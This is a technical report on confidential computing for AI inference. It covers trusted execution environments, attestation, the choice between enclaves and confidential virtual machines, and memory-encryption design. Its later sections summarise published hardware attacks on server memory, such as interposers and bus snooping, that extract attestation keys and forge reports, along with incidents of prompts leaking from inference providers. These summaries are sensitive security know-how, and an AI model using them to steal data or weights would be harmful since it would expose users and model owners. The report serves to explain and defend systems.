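# Setting the trusted boundary in confidential computing for AI: design choices and the cost of adding isolation later

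## What the trusted boundary is and when it becomes fixed

Confidential computing lets a customer run a program on somebody else's computer without the computer's owner being able to read the program's data, even while the program is using it. The processor keeps the program in a protected area of memory and signs a statement of which code is running there, which the customer can check remotely. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA make chips that can do this, and cloud companies rent out machines that contain them. The trusted boundary separates the components that may see or alter the protected data from those that may not. Whoever builds the system must decide which chips, software and services belong inside it.

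### One prompt on a rented machine

Suppose a lawyer asks a language model to summarise a confidential contract. The company that trained the model runs it on a machine rented from a cloud provider. The lawyer's browser encrypts the prompt before sending it, and in an ordinary service a front-end server decrypts it. The prompt then passes unencrypted through the machine's main memory, where software splits it into tokens (the word fragments a model works with), and into the memory of a graphics processor (GPU), which does most of the arithmetic. The answer returns by the same route. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, may be encrypted on disk, but the machine has to decrypt them before it can run the model.

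The decryption is hard to avoid. Inference, or running a trained model, consists largely of operations such as matrix multiplication. *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) explains that these operations need the actual values of the inputs and weights. Cryptographic methods can compute on data that stays hidden, but they are slow. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) cites roughly five minutes per token for a leading method on a model with 7 billion parameters.

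So the prompt sits unencrypted in memory, where several parties can get at it. In *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, Kerner (2026) names the host operating system, the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones) and anyone with privileged access. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, adds another customer on the same machine who exploits a flaw in the isolation between tenants, and anyone with physical access to the server (*Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing*, 2025). The same people and programs can reach the model's weights.

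Some inference providers do leak prompts. Over several months, researchers at the security company Dragos sent widely used AI services about two million prompts, each containing a unique web address and fake Amazon cloud credentials. When somebody tried the credentials, the researchers could tell which prompt that person had read. At least three providers showed signs of leaking, according to the anoni.net community's *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), and OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many such providers, removed three of them. The fake credentials don't show where in a provider's systems a prompt was read, but the location is known for one of the three. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, identifies that provider as Phala, which sells only hardware-protected inference. The breached server was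 running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection, and the attack also required breaking into a monitoring dashboard outside the protected area.

### What the hardware encloses and how outsiders check it

The field's standard definition comes from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body of hardware vendors, cloud providers and software developers. Its *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) defines the technology as the protection of data in use by computing in a "hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment". Data is "in use" while it is being processed, whereas older kinds of encryption protect data on a disk or on a network. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated area that gives some assurance that outsiders cannot view or change the data in it, or change the code. The outsiders include the host, meaning the machine's operating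 system, hypervisor and operator.

Confidential computing relies on hardware because software at one layer of a computer can usually override whatever runs above it. A protection in the operating system therefore fails against whoever controls the operating system. Moving the protection into the processor means the customer no longer has to trust the layers between the processor and their own software.

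Engineers call that list the trusted computing base (TCB), meaning all the hardware and software whose failure would break the protection. On an ordinary cloud machine, it includes the host's firmware, operating system and hypervisor. ANSSI divides the smaller TCB of a confidential system into a manufacturer's part (the processor, its memory encryption and the associated firmware) and a user's part (the code running inside the TEE). A flaw in either part can undermine the protection. In November 2026, an attacker ran malicious code at the provider NEAR AI by exploiting a flaw in SGLang, an open-source program for serving models that ran inside the TEE. According to Miller, the TEE itself worked as intended. The hardware had no way to detect that the program it protected was exploitable.

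A remote customer needs a way to check what is inside the trusted execution environment (TEE). When a TEE starts, the hardware computes a measurement, a cryptographic hash of the code and configuration loaded into it. Any change to the code produces a different hash. Attestation lets outsiders check this measurement. In the Confidential Computing Consortium's example, the verifier opens a secure channel and sends a fresh random challenge. The TEE's hardware signs the challenge together with its evidence about the software. The verifier then checks the signature, compares the evidence with reference values it already trusts, and confirms that the challenge is its own, so that nobody can replay an old report. Passing these checks can be a condition for giving the TEE a decryption key, which is how encrypted model weights are usually loaded.

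ANSSI points out that the host can add memory pages after startup that the attestation does not reflect. The usual remedy is a chain in which each piece of measured code verifies the next before launching it.

The 2022 analysis treats attestation as an optional feature of a TEE, although the definition of confidential computing requires it. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) concludes that a company that moves an unchanged application into a protected virtual machine and never checks an attestation is not doing confidential computing. The company does gain protection against snooping by the host, but no system would withhold the data if the host supplied a machine with the protection missing or out of date.

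### What the attacker controls

A definition like this is hard to use without a stated threat model. Sardar and Fetzer (2023) criticized the Consortium's white papers for comparing TEEs with other technologies without specifying one.

The usual assumption is that the attacker controls everything outside the TEE. For AI inference, Pattern Labs and Anthropic take this to include the network, the storage that holds the encrypted weights, and every machine in the system, even the one on which the TEE runs. An intruder, a dishonest employee, or one of the companies in the arrangement could have that much control.

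The Confidential Computing Consortium promises less protection against this attacker than the marketing does. Its stated aim is to make reading data through the platform during execution no longer "economically or logically viable". Its scope covers attacks through the host's software, on the attestation protocol and on the cryptography, but not tampering with the processor at the factory or denial of service. Denial of service is excluded because, as Reshetova and Bilbao note in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, the host still allocates processor time, memory and network bandwidth, and can refuse them at any moment. The cloud provider may be unable to read the lawyer's prompt, but it could still prevent the prompt from being answered.

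The sources disagree about physical attacks. The Consortium includes simpler ones in scope, such as eavesdropping on the wires between processor and memory, and excludes only long or invasive work on the chip. ANSSI reports that the hardware vendors exclude physical attacks from their security targets. A buyer therefore cannot infer the threat model from the term "confidential computing" and has to look it up for the particular chip. Unmitigated Risk's *What Is Confidential Computing, What It Isn’t*, a practitioner's essay, gives the same advice because TEEs differ in which resources they share with the host and how they attest.

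ANSSI judges that the boundary does not hold well enough against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks. It recommends confidential computing as an extra layer of defence, and tells customers who think their provider may be hostile to find another provider or use their own hardware. Unmitigated Risk counts more than 50 published attacks since 2017 but still concludes that most deployments are safer with a TEE than without one. These judgements are compatible because an administrator who could once simply read the memory now needs a side channel (information leaked by timing or access patterns), a device attached to the hardware, or a stolen root key. These requirements are a large obstacle for a curious employee but a smaller one for an intelligence service.

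### Why two owners can need different boundaries

Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish three parties to an inference. The model owner holds the weights, the data owner (here the lawyer) holds the prompt and the output, and the service provider runs the machines. The provider wants to assure the other two that it can see neither the weights nor the data. In their analysis, each party treats the others as potential attackers.

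The model owner and the data owner need different trusted boundaries, because the weights and the prompt take different paths through the machine. The model owner needs the weights to be unencrypted only inside the TEE, and the system that releases their key to be out of the provider's reach. The front-end server can sit outside the model owner's boundary, because no weights pass through it. A provider can decrypt prompts there and forward them to the TEE in the clear without exposing the weights. *Confidential Inference Systems* describes this arrangement as one of two options and notes that it leaves the data owner's confidentiality unprotected.

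The lawyer needs a different boundary. The prompt stays secret from the provider only if the TEE contains the component that decrypts it and any cache or document store that keeps parts of it. Unlike the model owner, the lawyer also worries that the serving program, which the model owner may well have written, might log prompts. The lawyer therefore needs a way to inspect that program as well as measure it. But if the weights are free to download, the lawyer does not care who reads them. Each party wants something inside the boundary that the other would leave out, so a service that advertises a "confidential" model may protect only the weights or only the prompts.

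Excluding the third party is also harder than this account implies. ANSSI finds that cloud providers commonly supply the firmware that starts a protected virtual machine, and often the virtual security chip that records later stages of its startup. This code is part of the TCB, but customers typically cannot control it.

### Four levels of decision

Chip designers set part of the trusted boundary years before a model exists, and the engineers who assemble a service set the rest. The table shows one way to order these decisions, from hardest to easiest to revise. This order is provisional, and the evidence may not support it.

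| Level | Decision | Who decides | What a later change requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon | How the chip isolates and encrypts memory and signs attestations | Chip makers | New chips |
| Enclosed unit | Whether the TEE holds part of a program, a whole program or a virtual machine | Application developers and cloud customers, from the units that chip makers support | A port of the application |
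| Interfaces to the host | Which inputs the enclosed software accepts from the host, and how it checks them | Operating-system and driver developers | A rewrite of drivers |
| Service architecture | Where prompts and weights become readable, and which services may handle them | Model owner and service provider | A redesigned service |

The ordering assumes that each level depends on those closer to the silicon, and that changes get more expensive the closer they are to it. The first claim is safer because it restates the reason for using hardware. A well-designed service cannot make up for a processor that lets the host read the service's memory. The claim about cost could be wrong at any level.

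The trusted boundary seems hardest to change once it is built into silicon. The Confidential Computing Consortium advises designers to keep cryptographic algorithms replaceable, but acknowledges that this is "generally impractical in hardware". Allen and colleagues describe how SGX, Intel's original design for protecting part of a program, guarded memory with a tree of integrity checks, which later server chips replaced with simpler encryption that scales to terabytes. The drawback is that the same data, written to the same address, always looks the same in encrypted form. Customers cannot reverse this design choice with a setting. Manufacturers can still fix some flaws through firmware, and attestations made afterwards show that the machine has the update.

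How hard it is to change the enclosed unit depends largely on the direction of the move. Putting an existing application into a protected virtual machine can require no change to its source code, so the move may take little work. Fitting it into an SGX enclave means splitting it into a trusted and an untrusted part. ANSSI recounts how developers avoided that work by using frameworks that load the entire application into the enclave, and so lost the small TCB that splitting was meant to provide. A team that starts with a virtual machine and later wants less code inside the boundary will have to split the application then.

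The interfaces to the host raise a different problem, because the software on the protected side was written to trust the host. Linux developers traditionally treated the hardware platform as trustworthy and expected attacks from user programs or from outside the machine. Reshetova and Bilbao list what a hostile host can now reach, including device registers, shared memory pages, interrupts, and calls between the virtual machine and the hypervisor. Through any of these, the host can send malformed data, or well-formed data with a harmful value, such as a false time or predictable input for the random number generator. Hardening a kernel against these attacks is slow, but every user of that kernel benefits, whereas each company has to port its own application. For a company deploying a model, this level may therefore be cheaper than the one below it or the one above.

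The framework is most open to challenge on service architecture. The Confidential Computing Consortium describes adoption as a series of steps that an organisation can take one at a time. The organisation first moves unchanged workloads into protected virtual machines, then configures its key servers to require attestation, and finally seals the virtual machine so that attestation covers the application itself, with remote logins disabled and logging restricted. Isolation has also been added to a product already on sale. Kerner reports that Cohere, a Canadian AI company, added an encrypted tier to its inference product in September 2026 at no extra charge. However, the processors and GPUs it used already had the necessary modes, and the price to customers does not show how much engineering the change required. ANSSI expects the work to be much heavier. It says that tying secrets to attestation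 "deeply changes" how organisations build and deploy their workloads, and that the tools for doing so are immature. If the agency is right, redesigning a service could cost more than moving an application into a virtual machine, and service architecture would belong above the enclosed unit in the table.

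## Choosing what to enclose: part of a program, a virtual machine or a whole server

An inference server like the one that answers the lawyer's prompt has five main parts: the web front end that decrypts requests, the tokenizer, a scheduler that groups requests into batches to keep the hardware busy, the model code, and a driver in the operating system's kernel that the model code uses to reach the GPU. Designers can enclose a few functions of this software, all of it, or the operating system as well. A larger unit is usually easier to adopt, but it puts more code in the trusted computing base (TCB).

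### What each unit encloses

The smallest unit is the process enclave, a protected region of memory inside one running program. Intel's SGX is the main example. Its TCB consists of the processor and the code in the enclave. The operating system stays outside, under the host's control, so enclave code cannot open a file or send a network packet by itself. Lind, Priebe and colleagues explain in *Glamdring* (2017) that the enclave has to pass such requests to ordinary code outside and check the results. Without these checks, a hostile operating system could mount an Iago attack, returning values that trick the program into revealing data. A developer who uses SGX directly has to define every call that crosses the boundary.

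Limited memory used to be another obstacle. The first version of SGX gave enclaves 128 MB of memory, according to Tsai, Porter and Vij in *Graphene-SGX*, whereas a model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 GB at two bytes per parameter. Newer server processors can protect a model of that size, but *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) still describes virtual machines as more suitable for large models.

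A confidential virtual machine (CVM) encloses a whole virtual machine, including its own "guest" operating system. *Architecting Trust* (Srivastava, 2023) dates AMD's first design, SEV, to 2017, Intel's TDX to 2020 and Arm's CCA to 2021. AMD's current version is SEV-SNP. According to *SoK* (2025), a review of trust in CVMs, the TCB of SEV-SNP includes the processor's microcode and the firmware of a separate security processor. The TCB also includes the guest kernel and every system service in the image, but not the hypervisor, which the host controls.

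Applications run in a CVM without changes, but the guest operating system has to support CVMs. For older images that lack this support, Ge, Kuo and Cui (2022) put a small hypervisor inside the CVM so that the image can run as it would on an ordinary machine.

AWS Nitro Enclaves are also virtual machines, despite the name. Amazon's own hypervisor and hardware isolate them, so the customer has to trust Amazon for that isolation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that outsiders can hardly verify a provider's limits on its own operators, although a third party has reviewed Amazon's. The developer packages the program as a container image and converts it to Amazon's enclave format. The enclave can communicate only through a tunnel to the host, so the developer also needs programs on the host to fetch the encrypted weights and relay network traffic.

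A container bundles a program with its libraries but normally shares a kernel with other containers on the machine. A confidential container runs inside a CVM instead, so developers can keep their existing images. This adds the guest kernel and the software that starts the containers to the TCB, and may also add the people who manage the containers. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) shows that an administrator of Kubernetes, the usual system for managing containers, can open a command line inside the CVM as its most privileged user. The administrator might well work for the cloud provider that the CVM was meant to exclude. *Parma* (2023) controls container management through an execution policy that attestation covers, so a remote party can check which rules the CVM enforces.

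The largest unit is a dedicated bare-metal server. The customer rents a whole machine with no other tenants and no hypervisor from the provider, and existing programs run unchanged. All the machine's firmware and software is in the TCB. However, renting a machine does not create a TEE. An ordinary bare-metal server protects its customer from other tenants, but much less from the provider, whose staff can still reach the hardware. Outsiders also have no proof of what is running unless the server has its own means of attestation. Apple, for example, designs its own AI servers to provide that proof.

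### Three ways to move an existing program in

Splitting a program keeps the most code out of the enclave. Developers can do it by hand, but they have to find every function that handles a secret. *Securing Application with Software Partitioning* (2017) compared four ways of dividing OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Possible designs range from one enclave for the whole program to a separate enclave for each secret.

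Glamdring, built by Lind and colleagues, automates much of this work for programs in C. The developer marks the variables that hold sensitive inputs and outputs. Glamdring follows the inputs forward to find every function that might read them or anything derived from them, then works backward from the outputs to find every function that might alter them. It puts both groups of functions in the enclave and generates the calls across the boundary, with checks on data entering the enclave.

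In tests on three programs, Glamdring enclosed between 22% and 40% of the code, and the split programs ran at 0.3 to 0.8 times their original speed. Much of the slowdown came from crossing the boundary. In LibreSSL, another encryption library, signing one certificate required entering the enclave 16,545 times. Moving two more functions inside reduced that to 6,617. Across the three programs, such changes raised throughput by a factor of 1.6 to 4 and added at most four functions to any enclave. Making the TCB as small as possible was therefore a poor choice, even for a team that cared about size.

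A library operating system avoids splitting the program. It runs inside the enclave, where it provides the operating-system functions the program expects, and passes to the host only the requests it cannot handle itself. Gramine, originally named Graphene, runs unmodified Linux programs. The developer writes a manifest that lists the files the program may use, hashes of the trusted ones, and the size of the enclave. SCONE, an alternative, originally required developers to recompile their programs against its own version of the standard C library.

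Starting a program this way can be slow, because each new process needs its own enclave. Tsai and colleagues found that compiling a small C file took 4.1 seconds instead of 0.2, mostly because the compiler started several processes. This delay would matter little for an inference server, which starts once and runs for days. The Apache web server, a more relevant comparison, lost 26% of its peak throughput.

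Lind and colleagues compared splitting with both library approaches on Memcached, a program that stores data in memory for fast retrieval.

| How Memcached ran | Lines of code in the enclave | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Without protection | None | 530,000–600,000 |
| Split with Glamdring | 42,800 | 160,000 |
| Whole program with SCONE | 149,298 | 270,000–330,000 |
| Whole program with Graphene | 746,716 | 65,000–95,000 |

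SCONE was faster than the split version because it avoided leaving the enclave, but it ran without network encryption, even though its line count includes that code. These results come from 2017 hardware, so they are more useful for comparing the approaches than for predicting the overhead of running a model today.

The third way, lift and shift, moves the unchanged program into a CVM. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) tried both this approach, using TDX, and Gramine. They found TDX considerably easier for complex programs. Gramine could slow the whole program down if it only partly supported a system call (a program's request to the operating system). However, Gramine sets up disk encryption automatically, which they had to do themselves with TDX.

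### One inference server in each unit

The table shows where the five parts of the inference server go for each unit, assuming both the prompt and the weights are secret. The first row applies Glamdring's rule that any code able to read or alter protected data belongs inside. It is a design exercise, not a system anyone has measured.

| Unit | Inside the boundary | Left outside | Access to a GPU |
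|---|---|---|---|
| Split SGX enclave | Prompt decryption, tokenizer, model code | Network handling, parts of the scheduler that need no text | None, as the driver cannot run in an enclave |
| SGX with a library operating system | Front end, tokenizer, scheduler, model code | The host's operating system | None, for the same reason |
| CVM | All five parts and the guest operating system | Hypervisor | Yes, if the GPU has a confidential mode |
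| Nitro Enclave | Front end, tokenizer, scheduler, model code | Network relay and the program that loads the enclave | Needs a protected link to the GPU |
| Confidential container | All five parts, the guest operating system and container software | Hypervisor and most of Kubernetes | As for a CVM |
| Bare-metal server | Everything, but without protection from the operator | Physical access and the provider's management tools | Yes |

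Splitting an inference program takes little code out of the trusted part, because almost every step handles the prompt, the weights or something computed from them. In LibreSSL, by contrast, only the code that handles one private key is sensitive. Splitting an inference program makes more sense when only the weights are secret, because the front end and tokenizer can then stay outside. Some earlier systems protected only parts of a model. Chrapek and colleagues cite Slalom, which sent some layers to an unprotected GPU and checked the results, but they consider its security weaker than that of a fully enclosed model.

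GPU support matters more to this choice than the line counts do. SGX enclaves run only in user mode, the restricted CPU mode used for applications, whereas a GPU driver runs in the kernel, so an SGX inference server has to compute on the CPU.

This is less of a handicap for small models. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2, Meta's 2023 language model, on a single processor and measured a slowdown of 4.8% to 6.2% with Gramine on SGX and 5.5% to 10.7% with TDX, relative to an unprotected bare-metal machine. Part of the TDX slowdown came from using a virtual machine, which was 1.8% to 5.4% slower than bare metal even without protection. Confidential mode slowed an NVIDIA H100 GPU by 4% to 8%. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, processing a few requests at a time cost up to twice as much per token on the protected GPU as on a processor with TDX. The difference disappeared at 128 simultaneous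 requests, and longer prompts also favoured the GPU.

On a machine with two processors, SGX's slowdown rose as high as 230%, mainly because its software could not place data in the memory closest to the processor using it. TDX lost between 12% and 24% on two processors. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, did not fit in the memory attached to one processor, so SGX's low overhead applies only to smaller models. Of the units in the table, a company serving a large model on GPUs needs a CVM or a confidential container built on one.

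### Small TCB or compatibility

One argument for a small TCB is that more code contains more bugs. An attacker needs only one exploitable flaw in an enclave, because all the code there can reach the secrets. In *Veil*, Ahmad, Ou and colleagues (2023) apply this argument to CVMs, which usually run Linux. The Linux kernel has more than 31 million lines of code, and researchers discover hundreds of vulnerabilities in it every year. Many of those lines are drivers that a given virtual machine never loads, so the total overstates the exposure, but the remaining code is still far larger than the code in a split enclave.

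*The Road to Trust* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) points out that a CVM's attestation measurement covers the software it starts with, but an operating system can load or create new code at any time. If an attacker takes over the guest kernel after startup, the machine may run code quite different from what its customers checked.

Tsai and colleagues think the concern about size is exaggerated. They counted about 1.35 million lines for Graphene, almost all of them in glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. Graphene's own code came to about 56,000 lines, against 99,000 for SCONE, which used a smaller C library. They also cite research in which code size predicted reported vulnerabilities only when programs differed in size by a factor of ten or more. This supports their view that the choice between Graphene and SCONE matters little for security, but it is less helpful to defenders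 of the CVM, since Linux is more than ten times larger than either.

Their better argument is that enclosing more code can reduce the number of calls between the enclave and the host, each of which a hostile host might abuse. Glamdring's split of Memcached needed 41 calls into the enclave and 146 out of it, while Graphene used 28 calls to the host for any program it ran. Its developers judged that the enclave could check the host's response to 18 of these calls, and that only two of the other ten left it open to attacks beyond denial of service. A small enclave may therefore be harder to secure than a large one if its interface has more calls.

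The attack on NEAR AI also shows the limits of using a smaller operating system. It exploited a flaw in SGLang, the program that served the model, and any of the units in the table would have contained much of that program. For an inference provider, shrinking the serving software may be as useful as removing the kernel from the TCB. Tsai and colleagues recommend getting an application running first and reducing its TCB afterwards. That advice is sound only if the later reduction is practical, which has become more plausible as researchers find ways to divide a CVM internally.

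### Isolating parts within a CVM

AMD's SEV-SNP offers four privilege levels inside each CVM. For every page of memory, the hardware records which levels may read, write or execute it. A small program called the security monitor can run at the highest level and put the guest kernel at a lower one. An attacker who controls the kernel still cannot read the pages the monitor has reserved. Intel has a comparable feature for TDX.

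Veil uses these levels to create enclaves that the guest kernel cannot read. The framework and its protected services take about 4,100 lines of code. Ahmad and colleagues moved five programs into such enclaves, including a web server and two databases, by changing about 200 lines in each. The programs ran 4.9% to 63.9% slower. Switching between levels caused much of this slowdown, because every switch goes through the hypervisor and takes about 7,100 processor cycles. Common system calls took 3.3 to 7.1 times as long. Software outside the enclaves slowed by less than 2%, so the slowdown mainly affects the parts that need extra protection. However, Veil requires changes to the hypervisor, which a cloud customer cannot make alone.

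Later systems removed that requirement. NestedSGX, which Wang and colleagues built, imitates SGX inside a CVM and works with an unmodified hypervisor. On average, it slowed programs that mostly compute by less than 2% and those that mostly read and write data by less than 16%. An earlier system, vSGX, put the enclave in a second virtual machine and took about five minutes to start a 256 MB enclave.

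NestedSGX still needed adapted programs. Kariuki, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Extended SGX Enclaves inside Confidential Virtual Machines*, present TEEVisor, which runs existing SGX programs unchanged, including those that use Gramine or SCONE. They report a slowdown of less than 5% on computing tasks and about 12% on a database running under SCONE. Performance also depended heavily on the library operating system. Memcached lost almost no throughput under SCONE, but under Gramine it lost 40% with a queue that avoids leaving the enclave and more than 80% without one. Even so, a team that starts with a CVM may later be able to put an application in an enclave without splitting it, which would make the choice of what to enclose easier to reverse than it first appeared.

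The same privilege levels can protect the rest of the CVM from a program. *Confining Untrusted Programs within Confidential VMs* (2024) presents Cabin, a framework that confines untrusted software and filters its system calls. An inference provider might use it for a third-party tool that reads uploaded documents. The prototype slowed a general computing benchmark by about 5% and an encryption benchmark by about 10%. *PS-UIE* (2026) uses the highest privilege level to check the integrity of the programs that a CVM runs, which addresses part of the problem with code loaded after startup.

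None of these measurements involves a GPU, but ENCLAVEX was tested with one. It also requires no special privilege levels. A module in the guest kernel measures the model-serving program, and a separate service releases the decryption keys only if the measurement matches the customer's policy. The kernel also blocks attempts to copy the program's memory. A Kubernetes administrator who enters the CVM should therefore find neither the keys nor the unencrypted data. Schambach and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an NVIDIA H200 and measured no slowdown beyond that caused by the CVM and the GPU's confidential mode.

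ENCLAVEX's low overhead comes with weaker isolation than Veil's. ENCLAVEX relies on the guest kernel to measure the program and protect its memory, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in the kernel could defeat both. Moving the model code into a Veil-style enclave would not be enough, because the prompt would still pass through a GPU driver in the kernel. Either the driver would have to move into the enclave too, or the enclave itself would have to encrypt the data for the GPU.

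## Memory protection decided in silicon, and attackers with physical access

Whichever unit a team encloses, the lawyer's prompt and the model's weights are in memory chips outside the processor most of the time. An engine in the processor's memory controller encrypts data when it leaves the processor and decrypts it when it returns. The chip maker fixes the engine's design. In 2025, researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to tap the wires between processor and memory and extract keys used for Intel's attestations.

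### Secrecy, integrity and freshness

Memory protection can provide secrecy, integrity and freshness. Secrecy means that someone who reads the memory chips learns nothing about the data. Integrity means that the processor detects any change someone else made to the data. Freshness means that it also detects when someone has put back an old value they recorded.

Secrecy is enough to protect a locked machine's memory from a thief who can read it only once, but attestation also needs integrity and freshness. *A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors* (Gueron, 2016) describes the engine in Intel's first SGX and explains why it had to provide all three. Without freshness, an attacker could let the processor measure a legitimate enclave and then overwrite its code with a recording of a forged one. The processor would then attest to the legitimate program while running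 the forged one.

Processors read and write memory in 64-byte blocks called cache lines. For every protected line, the first SGX stored a version number that changed with each write. The engine mixed the version and the line's address into the encryption, so the same data had a different encrypted form every time. It also computed a 56-bit tag from the encrypted line, its address, its version and secret keys. The tag gives integrity because an attacker without the keys can't produce the right one for altered data. But an attacker can restore an old line along with its old tag and version, which still match. *MGX* (2020), a proposal for protecting accelerator memory, makes the same point about any scheme that checks only tags.

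A hash tree closes this gap by protecting the version numbers. The chip has far too little room to hold them all, so the engine packs eight versions into one line of ordinary memory, with a tag that depends on a counter one level up. Those counters are also stored eight to a line, with a tag that depends on a counter at the next level, and so on up to a top level small enough to stay on the chip. Each write advances every counter on the path from the line to the top. To restore an old line undetected, an attacker would also have to restore the counter on the chip, which they cannot access. (A textbook hash tree stores hashes of the level below instead of counters.) If any tag fails to match, the engine discards the data and blocks all memory access until the machine restarts with new keys.

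Even this design exposes which addresses a program uses and when it writes to them, which Gueron did not try to hide. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019) later recovered most of the sensitive data from a spell checker and from Memcached, both running in SGX, by watching the memory bus during a single run.

### How the tree grows with memory

The first SGX protected 128 MB of memory by default, of which programs could use 96 MB. Tags and versions took another 24 MB, and the levels of the tree took 1.5 MB, 192 KB, 24 KB and 4 KB, the last of which was stored on the chip. The rest was padding. Reading one line could require fetching six lines from memory: the data, its tag, its version and three levels of the tree. A small cache of recent versions and counters reduced this to two fetches when the version was already cached.

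These figures allow an estimate for larger memories. For N bytes of data, the tags and the versions take N/8 each, and every level of the tree is an eighth the size of the one below. The total is

N/8 + (N/8)(1 + 1/8 + 1/64 + …) ≈ N/8 + N/7 ≈ 0.27N.

Storage therefore grows in proportion to memory, while the number of reads rises by one each time memory grows eightfold. The first row below gives Gueron's figures. The other two rows extend his layout, keeping 4 KB on the chip.

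| Protected data | Tags and versions | Tree levels in memory | Most lines fetched per read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 MB | 24 MB | 1.7 MB | 6 |
| 64 GB | 16 GB | 1.1 GB | 9 |
| 512 GB | 128 GB | 9.1 GB | 10 |

Keeping the limit at six reads for 512 GB would require 16 MB on the chip instead of 4 KB. Storage is easier to reduce because most of it is tags and versions, which other layouts pack more tightly. *SecScale* (Sunny, Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2024) puts the counters for 512 GB at just over 8 GB.

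The slowdown depends on how well a program fits in protected memory. Gueron measured an average slowdown of 5.5%, and at most 14%, for a Go-playing program that stayed entirely within the protected region. In simulations by Sunny and colleagues, the tree alone reduced performance by 17% with 128 MB protected and by 34% in Penglai, an academic design that covers 512 GB. The two trees differ in structure, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. When programs ran out of protected memory, moving pages in and out of the 128 MB region reduced performance by 82%, even when the simulation assumed the tree added no overhead.

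The 7-billion-parameter model from the previous section needs roughly 150 times the protected memory that the first SGX offered. Extending the tree to cover it would at least double the memory traffic for reading weights, because Gueron's design fetches at least two lines from memory for every line of weights. When a server handles one request at a time, the model reads nearly all its weights for each token.

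### What the server designs kept

Intel dropped the tree when it brought SGX to large servers. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025; first published by Intel in 2021) explains why. Developers had begun to put whole applications into enclaves, for which the paper cites Graphene as an example, and this undermined the assumption that enclaves would need little memory. A choice made for convenience in software thus helped to weaken the protection in silicon, so software decisions can influence chip design as well as the reverse.

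Server SGX encrypts memory with AES-XTS, a method also used for disks. The encryption uses the address but no version number, so it needs no extra storage or reads and can cover up to 512 GB. Without a version number, the encryption is also deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext.

The tree had also blocked an attack called aliasing, in which two addresses lead to the same place in memory. An attacker can use the second address to get around the checks on the first. Intel replaced this defense with a spare bit in the memory's error-correction storage, which marks each line that SGX wrote, and firmware that searches for aliases at startup. Johnson and colleagues acknowledged that they could add no hardware that would detect aliases between two protected addresses while the machine was running.

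TDX inherits this design but can add a tag to each line. Intel (2026) calls the version with tags "cryptographic integrity mode" and the version without them "logical integrity mode". The tag is kept in the error-correction storage, so it needs no extra reads, but it leaves less room for correcting memory errors. Intel's paper gives the tag's length as 28 bits in one place and 29 in another. Gueron estimated that forging a 56-bit tag by guessing would take about 2 million years at one attempt per millisecond. At that rate, forging a 28-bit tag would take about three days, although a failed attempt on a real server would take far longer than a millisecond. The tag also doesn't ensure freshness, because an old line still matches its old tag.

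AMD's SEV-SNP also uses deterministic encryption. Its integrity protection relies on access checks that stop the hypervisor from overwriting or remapping a virtual machine's pages. Sunny and colleagues say it provides integrity but not freshness. The table separates these designs' protections against the host's software from their protections against someone with a device on the memory bus.

| Design | Against the host's software | Secrecy on the bus | Integrity on the bus | Freshness on the bus |
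|---|---|---|---|---|
| First SGX | All three properties | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Server SGX, or TDX in logical integrity mode | All three | Only if the attacker sees each encrypted value once | No | No |
| TDX in cryptographic integrity mode | All three | Same limit | Partial; replayed data passes | No |
| SEV-SNP | Secrecy, plus access checks against tampering and replay | Same limit | No | No |

### Attacks on server memory, 2024 to 2026

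The first of these attacks, BadRAM, dates from 2024 and did not need a device on the bus. At startup, the processor reads each memory module's layout from a small chip on the module. *BadRAM* (De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues, 2025) showed that false information in this chip could create aliases and get around SEV-SNP's access checks. heise online's *BadRAM* reports that attackers had more options on AMD's server processors than on Intel's. According to *Rogue Memory*, the researchers' own account, TDX and server SGX resisted the attack because they already had the startup search and the marker bit. AMD and Intel then added checks to their firmware.

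Battering RAM (2025), by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, defeats those checks. It uses an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its slot, which costs about $50 according to a conference abstract reposted by cysecstream (2026). The board behaves normally while the firmware looks for aliases and creates them later, exploiting the gap Johnson and colleagues had left open. The attack works on machines with DDR4, the older of the two current types of server memory. Intel (2025) confirms that it gave the researchers arbitrary read and write access to memory protected by SGX. The Hacker News (2025) reports that an attacker can corrupt or replay encrypted data on both SGX and SEV-SNP.

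The WireTap and TEE.fail attacks, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, read memory traffic without altering it. Because the encryption is deterministic, the researchers could build a dictionary that matched encrypted values to the data behind them. WireTap used this method to attack SGX's attestation keys on DDR4 machines. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of the devices for WireTap and Battering RAM at between $50 and $1,000.

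TEE.fail extended the method to newer DDR5 memory, and so to TDX and current AMD processors. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Poster*, built their equipment from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. They extracted an Intel machine's key for certifying attestations, although attestation showed the machine as fully up to date. They could then sign false reports for software running without protection, and they also passed attestation for NVIDIA's GPU confidential mode. They recovered a signing key from inside a CVM on AMD's Zen 5 processors, despite a new feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor.

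The forged reports make this more serious than a break-in at one server. A model owner who releases decryption keys to any machine with a valid attestation could send the weights to an attacker's unprotected computer, even if the owner's own servers are secure.

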